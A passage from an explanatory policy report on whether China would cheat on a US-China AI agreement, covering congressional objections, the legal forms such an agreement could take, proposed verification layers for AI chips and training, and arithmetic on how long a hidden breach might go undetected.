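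Neither of their precedents fits the charge exactly. They themselves say the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to stop it. Such a failure of enforcement was also Gordon Humphrey's main worry about SALT II. The Soviet record was mixed, since Moscow hid a germ weapons programme but kept to the SALT II ceilings.

They also argued that verification would be close to impossible whatever China intended, because the same model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign within hours, with nothing for an inspector to see. They wrote that the competition depends on computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings".

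Dodge and Hochberg instead wanted the United States to deny China advanced chips, including those it could reach through cloud services and "the chips already in the wild". If American officials could track chips well enough to do that, they could use some of the same information to check a limit on computing power. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that export controls do not need China's cooperation and are still useful when some chips get through, whereas a treaty limit that China partly evaded might leave the United States worse off than no limit at all. That is a reasonable answer, but in giving it they would concede that inspectors could count at least some of what matters.

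Top Trump administration officials also doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, and Trump's team was divided over whether to negotiate at all. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, said on Fox News that the Cold War had been different because the United States could check what the Soviets did. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quoted him as saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify."

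Sacks treated Soviet arms control as the case where verification worked, while Dodge and Hochberg cited it as a warning. Sacks was saying much the same about the Chinese as Senator Jake Garn had said about the Soviets in 1979.

Sacks also said that China had "already rejected" slowing down the most advanced AI. That seems to conflict with the claim that Beijing wants a treaty in order to break it, though both could be true if China favours rules on how people use AI but refuses limits on how powerful it becomes. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security doubted that Beijing saw loss of control over AI as a problem to negotiate about, especially from a position of weakness. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought China was becoming more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind.

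### Losing the race

Much of the opposition in Congress was about falling behind China, not about cheating. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was discussing domestic rules for American companies when he said that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI (Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Trump wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and called warnings about the technology's dangers a hoax. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said that nobody could halt AI because China was going at full speed, and that if there were going to be killer robots, they should be American. His remark was reported in Spanish by a Russian state outlet, in RT en Español's *Si van a ser robots asesinos, que sean estadounidenses* (2026), so his English wording may have been slightly different.

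Guthrie's position was closer to the cheating charge. In September he said that halting development would amount to giving up the competition, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul unui congresman*. On 8 October he said that a worldwide pause would be hard to enforce. "China's not going to stop," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. He might have meant that China would refuse to sign an agreement, or that it would cheat by signing one and carrying on.

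In the radio interview *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly and Feng, 2026), the White House correspondent Emily Feng summarized the argument of Trump and his advisers that China might make a promise "but then flake out" and use the time to pass the United States.

An example shows the difference between the two objections. Suppose American models are six months ahead and, without an agreement, both countries would advance at the same speed. If both freeze their best systems for a year and comply, the lead is still six months when the freeze ends. If the agreement instead lets both sides develop up to the current American level, China can reach that level in six months and eliminate the American lead without cheating.

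If China agreed to the freeze and secretly ignored it, working at full speed, it would end the year six months ahead. If secrecy slowed the work to half speed, it would only draw level. The cheating objection so depends a good deal on how fast a hidden programme could go. A different treaty text could satisfy a senator who fears the ceiling, while one who fears the hidden programme would need better verification. Neither change would satisfy a senator who thinks the United States should extend its lead as fast as it can.

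The size of the actual American lead also matters, because the smaller it is, the less time a cheater would need to close it. Accounts of the lead differed widely. Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot", while Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) cited Stanford University's annual AI Index for a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. Sputnik is another Russian state outlet, and a gap in test scores does not translate directly into months of lead.

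The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China under licence. Feng called it "a big tension" to want to beat China while selling it the hardware that would help it win. Trump may have thought the sales were worth the risk, but they make it harder to believe that fear of falling behind was his only reason for refusing limits.

### What the evidence shows

Dodge and Hochberg supported their case with examples of recent Chinese conduct. They disclosed that Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, had written most of the section containing these examples and that they had then edited it.

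The chip examples used to support this charge involve American export controls, which China never promised to respect and objects to. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled the manufacturers Dell and Supermicro about where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organizations seeking to use such chips through cloud services, a practice that may not have broken any American rule at the time. Smuggling shows that some buyers will go to great lengths to get chips and that an agreement limiting chips would be hard to police, but not that the Chinese government breaks its promises.

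Chinese companies have also been accused of copying American models. A developer can train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than matching it from scratch. Dodge and Hochberg thought that the Chinese company DeepSeek had "almost certainly" done this with Western models, despite prohibitions on such use. The US government accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and China answered that Washington was trying to suppress its companies. If the accusation is true, the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and perhaps the law, but not an agreement between the two governments.

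Casar drew the opposite conclusion from the copying, arguing that if Chinese models learn from American ones, an American pause would slow China down as well. That would weaken the fear of losing the race, at least while Chinese developers depended on American models. An American pause would not stop China from doing its own research in secret.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's software to run most of an espionage campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies. About four of the break-ins succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg found it telling that China had proposed worldwide rules for AI only a few months earlier. But governments, including the United States, spy on the countries they negotiate with.

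Only one part of the article's evidence concerns commitments that China had made. The article claims that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid enforcement. This is the right kind of evidence for a charge of cheating, but the article does not name a specific clause that China broke.

A US-China agreement on commercial hacking would have supported their case better, but they do not discuss it. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese break-ins at American firms around that time, although the decline had started before the agreement. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign, allegedly carried out in association with China's Ministry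 of State Security. US officials said the campaign violated the 2015 promise. China denied the charge, and no trial has tested the evidence.

The 2015 promise is the closest case to what opponents of an AI agreement fear. Like the Shenzhen understanding, it was political and had no inspectors. American officials concluded after about three years that China had broken it, and its wording was clear enough for them to say so. An AI espionage campaign like the one in 2025 might break it again if the hackers were stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies, but not if they were gathering intelligence for the government.

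### China's reply

Chinese officials and commentators mostly questioned why Americans wanted an agreement, rather than discussing whether China would keep one. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down, for cooperation with China and for continued limits on its access to advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI. The commerce ministry had already accused the United States of trying to "monopolize computing power". *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook".

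Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, accused the American companies of wanting others to stop while they kept going. "No company will actually slow down," he told *Global Times*, in comments relayed by Sputnik. An account linked to Chinese state media demanded that the United States show that its safety rules worked on its own companies before the two governments held substantive talks.

Americans supplied some of the evidence for this view. In the CNBC interview where he described the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that "we must stay ahead". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said that "you cannot do safety from second place". An agreement that froze both countries where they were, while export controls stayed in force, would protect the American lead.

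The safety concerns may still be sincere, since a limit can protect one country's lead and also reduce a danger to both. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, warned in September that AI threatened the country's political security and critical infrastructure. One US official told the Los Angeles Times that this reflected what Xi's government was thinking in private. China's reply also doesn't address whether it would cheat, because a government with good reason to resent a limit may evade it for the same reason.

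### Talking without trust

Supporters of talks did not claim that Beijing was trustworthy. Amodei told CBS News that the hardest part of his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too. He thought a speed limit on AI progress was a long-term aim that would be very difficult to agree on. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group that advised Sanders on his bill, wanted an agreement with mutual monitoring, so that neither country could build machines that improve themselves without human control.

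Others wanted less than a formal agreement. Samm Sacks, who studies China at Johns Hopkins University, thought one "may be near impossible". She said Trump and Xi only needed to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries, which would give their officials room to work. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, also argued for building up a dialogue.

This approach relies on each government's interest in its own safety. As Feng pointed out, China has no obvious reason to build a model that could destroy humanity, including China. Either government would also gain little by hiding an accident that was about to spread to the other. Bessent made a similar point about the Shenzhen understanding when he said that keeping a human in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

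The argument from common interest gets weaker as the stakes rise. A government might well build a more powerful system in secret if it believed it could control the system and that its rival was about to build one. Dodge and Hochberg expected every state to undermine rules that held it back. Common interest might sustain a warning channel, but probably not a pause.

### Testing a forecast

The American charge about Russia's INF missile rested on a treaty limit and on flight tests that other governments could check. The charge that China would cheat on an AI agreement has no comparable basis, because no such agreement exists and nobody yet knows what it would limit or how the two sides would check compliance. China's past conduct can make the prediction more or less plausible, but it cannot confirm or refute it.

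Dodge and Hochberg also advised the United States not to sign. If it follows that advice, their claim that China would cheat will never be tested.

The incident channel might provide a small test. If China reported an accident it could easily have concealed, sceptics would have some reason to revise their view. A lack of reports would show little, because the two governments had not announced which incidents they must report. Even a good record of reporting incidents would be weak evidence that China would keep to a pause, because it would give up far more by pausing.

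## What a vote on an AI agreement would turn on

If a president reached an agreement with China to limit AI, its legal form would determine how many members of Congress its opponents had to win over and how easily the next president could withdraw from it.

### Treaty, statute, agreement or pledge

| Form | Votes needed | Who can block it | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | 34 senators | By giving the notice the treaty requires, in practice without Congress |
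| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each, and usually 60 senators to end debate | 41 senators, or half the House | Perhaps by giving notice alone, but the act stays law until Congress repeals it |
| Executive agreement | None | Nobody, unless it needs a new law or money | On his own authority |
| Political pledge | None | Nobody, unless it needs a new law or money | By ceasing to observe it |

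Presidents used all four forms of agreement with Moscow. Both houses approved the SALT I limits on missiles, an executive agreement set up the 1963 hotline, and SALT II survived as a pledge until Reagan dropped it in 1986. The Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions is also a pledge. Agreements without checks are common. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden, found that nearly 40% of 128 arms agreements made since 1817 had no oversight.

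Under a 1961 law, the president needs a treaty or an act of Congress, not just an executive agreement, to commit the United States to limiting its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner." Nobody has tested whether an AI model trained by a private company counts as an armament. Politicians who say that whoever wins AI wins everything would find it hard to argue that such a model is not one.

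Private companies also own most of the American chips that an agreement would cover, and a president needs legal authority to stop a company from training a model. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, Congress had to pass a separate law in 1998 to apply it to American firms. A treaty that limited training would probably also need both Senate approval and a separate law. Even if opponents could not find the 34 senators needed to block the treaty, they might still find the 41 needed to filibuster the law.

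A president short of votes would be tempted to settle for a pledge, but China would have little reason to give up much for a promise that the next president could drop on his first day. China was a party to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the Obama administration treated as a political commitment and the Trump administration left in 2018.

### What inspectors could count

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement start with chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months in data centers that use a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies make those chips.

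According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, inspectors would have to confirm both that a country's declared computing did what the country said it did and that the country had no large-scale undeclared computing. The paper describes six layers of checks, any one of which could in principle confirm both if governments built it fully.

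| Layer | What it would do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Record what each chip has run, for confidential checking | Unsolved technical problems; some existing chips may need replacing |
| Devices on the links between chips | Compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for all the computing used | Unsolved technical problems; a computer cluster that both sides trust |
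| Whistleblower programmes | Let employees report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Reveal inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Look for violations of every kind | Already exists, but outsiders cannot easily check its findings |

Baker and colleagues thought the three layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Until engineers made substantial progress, they expected that a determined government could defeat the three that rely on devices. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they worked from published research and 18 interviews, and many of the devices have not yet been built and tested.

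Scher and Thiergart, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, had reached a similar judgement in November 2024. They wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. One kind of tamper-resistant device, attached to existing chips, could probably be ready in under two years, but most of the other methods would need years of research.

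On-site access can often replace monitoring technology. A government that does not trust a remote sensor can ask to station inspectors at the site instead, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at missile plants in Votkinsk and Utah.

An agreement could require much less than a limit. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considered one in which both countries kept developing AI but declared any very large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. He called this a weaker bargain than a cap but still useful, because each side would have less reason to fear a surprise. Senators who oppose a pause might accept it, since the United States would not have to slow down.

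### What the proposals leave unchecked

The most demanding proposal is a full draft treaty, also from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². By its estimate, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft would therefore leave groups of up to 16 such chips alone and give governments 120 days to move all larger groups into declared sites, although its timetable for registering the smallest of these larger groups runs into a second year.

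Existing chips are a problem for this plan. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They estimate that 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level in about 12 days, so even if inspectors found 99% of the smaller number, the remaining chips could still break the treaty's main rule.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had already released a model that took three times as much computing as the proposed limit. A defender of the treaty could therefore argue that a small breach would not matter, as Harold Brown did about undetected Soviet cheating in 1979. That argument would be less convincing if 100,000 chips were missing.

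Baker and colleagues left small-scale work out of their plan because checking it would intrude on ordinary computer users and need more precise methods. They acknowledged that a model may not have to run on a large scale to be dangerous.

New ideas are the hardest thing to monitor. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, so a fixed limit on computing would allow better models each year. They therefore propose restricting the research itself and checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and records of where researchers work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, but they accept that a small group might go unnoticed. In the United States, a research ban would also raise a free-speech question that the courts have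 not settled even for nuclear secrets.

Christopher Ford, who handled nonproliferation at the State Department in Trump's first term, doubts that inspectors could see what matters in an AI system. He argues in *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition* (2025) that Cold War monitors could see silos and submarines, whereas an AI system's important abilities may lie deep in its code. Showing an inspector a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would amount to handing over the model.

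Baker and colleagues wanted devices that could confirm compliance without revealing the model. Daley calls it conjecture whether such devices could protect the model's secrets from a hostile government.

### A suspected breach

Under the MIRI draft, a government that suspects another of cheating notifies it. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, an Executive Council can order an inspection, and the accused must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions.

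These deadlines are much shorter than anything in the SALT process, where some disputes took years. But the council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and it could order an inspection only if all its members agreed. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites. The council would be no more able than the SALT I commission in Geneva to rule on the accusation that worries senators most.

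The draft also allows a government with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence to act alone. As a last resort, it could sabotage or bomb the other country's AI facilities, and the other parties promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation. Opponents in the Senate would need only to point out that this also applies to Chinese attacks on American data centres.

Leaving the proposed treaty would require 12 months' notice, twice as long as under the INF Treaty. The departing country would have to hand over its larger groups of AI chips or permanently disable them. A president could probably still give notice without Congress, but the country would lose much of its AI industry as a result. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they sketch a gradual path towards it that begins with declarations and information sharing.

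### Eight months unseen

The Reagan administration's "effective" standard was that a violator should gain nothing from a militarily significant breach. In AI, the gain from a breach depends largely on how long it goes unnoticed.

The British government's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of task the best AI systems could complete reliably was doubling about every four months. It measured a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. If one country stops at today's level while the other secretly continues, the ratio between them after *t* months, with a doubling time of *D* months, is

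2^(*t*/*D*)

After eight months, or two doublings, the violator's best model could do tasks that take a person four days if the compliant country's best model could do tasks that take one day. If governments then spent three months arguing about the evidence, the violator's model could do tasks nearly seven times as long as the compliant country's could. In 1997, Washington took almost three months to drop a mistaken charge about the Kara Sea earthquake.

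The estimate of two doublings in eight months assumes that a hidden programme would advance as fast as the whole open industry does now. At half that speed, it would achieve only one doubling in that time. The estimate also assumes that the trend continues and that the compliant country makes no progress. The last assumption would hold under a complete pause, but not if the agreement only required countries to declare large training runs.

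The same arithmetic shows how good the monitoring would have to be. If a senator wants no more than a 10% chance that a breach goes undetected for eight months, the monitors would need about a 25% chance of detecting it each month, because 0.75 to the eighth power is about 0.10. A senator who wanted the same limit at four months would need a monthly chance of about 44%.

Suppose also, for illustration, that each of the six layers has a 10% chance a month of catching a breach. The three layers that rely on people would together have a 27% chance, which would satisfy the first senator. All six would have a 47% chance, which would satisfy the second.

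That calculation treats the layers as independent, as the 1979 Mershon Center estimate treated the stages of building a Soviet missile. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely" independent, but a programme run by a small and loyal staff might be hard for whistleblowers, interviewers and spies to expose. If those three layers always succeeded or failed together, they would have only a 10% chance of detecting a breach each month, and a breach would have a 43% chance of going undetected for eight months.

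The length of the tasks an AI model can complete does not measure military advantage. The tests behind this figure are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. A model that can do tasks four times as long does not make a country's weapons four times as good, because the country's armed forces still have to connect the model to their equipment and learn to use it.

Paul Nitze argued that a hidden missile is useless without tests and trained crews. His argument applies to AI in a tank or a drone, but less well to cyberattacks, because a government might use a new model to launch one without visible preparation.

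### Which old remedies carry over

The record of inspection in nuclear arms control is encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest system for each of three kinds of agreement: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian forces, and test bans. Earlier, weaker systems had missed serious violations, including Iraq's secret bomb programme, and governments improved them afterwards. Baker concluded that governments should start with a limited system for AI that they could quickly strengthen later. By his count, though, the strongest systems had faced at most a few serious attempts to cheat, and the record would not include any violation that nobody discovered.

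*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, rated the verification of 31 agreements and gave START I, New START and the INF Treaty the highest scores. It explains these scores by arguing that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections because each wanted to inspect the other. However, the Iran deal came fourth even though Iran had no right to inspect anyone.

China and the United States might each want to see inside the other's data centres, but the MIRI draft would require Chinese inspectors to approve every large American training run in person, after checking its code. Senators could object to this much more strongly than Jesse Helms objected to foreign inspectors in American chemical companies.

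Staffing would be another problem. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, note that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

A standing body for disputes, like the Geneva commission, could clear up an honest misunderstanding about an unexplained burst of computing, but it would help much less if one side had decided to exploit the agreement's wording. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an inspection, because governments rarely ask for challenge inspections of a country with a powerful protector. This would avoid the veto in the MIRI draft, but the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as unusual.

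Daley wants American and Chinese scientists to test monitoring methods for AI before their governments take fixed positions, much as the joint nuclear explosions of 1988 largely settled the dispute over Soviet test yields before the Senate voted. He cites the international group of scientists who spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the test ban, and notes that the work on AI cannot take that long. Scientists would also have to keep recalibrating an instrument for judging AI training as chips and methods changed, whereas the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan stayed the same after the Americans had measured it.

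**Rules on declassification.** An AI agreement could specify what each government may publish about a suspected breach, to avoid the secrecy that made the INF charge easier for Russia to deny. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides should test the monitoring methods and publish its conclusions and margins of error while keeping the methods secret. This would help with records that an agreement requires companies to produce, but not if the best evidence came from a spy.

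**Conditions set by the Senate.** These are the easiest to copy from past treaty votes. Senators could demand regular reports on Chinese compliance, continued export controls on chips, or a funded plan to restart American training if China cheated. Similar conditions helped win over doubtful Republicans in 1997. Senators could also propose conditions designed to kill the agreement, such as certification that no hidden chips exist, which no president could honestly give.

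Trump, or a successor with similar views, might find it easier to win Republican support for an agreement with China because of his scepticism, as Reagan did with Moscow. That would not make the agreement easier to verify, and the president would first have to want one.

Some of these remedies conflict. Daley argues that governments restrict inspectors because they fear spying, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a finding from seismology, and a vote on an AI agreement would involve the same kind of judgement.

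### After a breach comes to light

Sceptics can accept all of this and still ask what the United States would do if it caught China cheating, as Gordon Humphrey asked about the Soviets in 1980. Protests and sanctions did not stop Russia from deploying the missile disputed under the INF Treaty or North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

The objection is stronger for AI because models are easy to copy. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch workers destroy a missile, but nobody could be sure that every copy of a trained model had been destroyed. Daley writes that a system which detects a banned training run only after the developer has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants monitoring during training, and penalties agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or loss of market access.

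Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she proposes making cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that both governments would find it rational to comply. She wants them to agree on early warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and on which work would stop when those signs appeared.

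The United States could penalize China for cheating by no longer licensing the sale of advanced chips to it or by resuming its own training. Resuming training would let American companies compete again, but they would not recover the lost time unless they had kept their chips and staff ready. Senators could insist on that readiness as a condition of approval, much as Sam Nunn wanted higher defence spending in return for supporting SALT II, though China might see it as preparation to break the agreement.

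AI differs most from nuclear weapons in why either side would want a limit. Some Cold War agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. Daley points out that if a lead in AI were lasting and decisive, the country in front would have no reason to accept even advance warning. Better monitoring would not persuade a senator who thinks that an AI lead would be lasting and decisive and that the United States is ahead.
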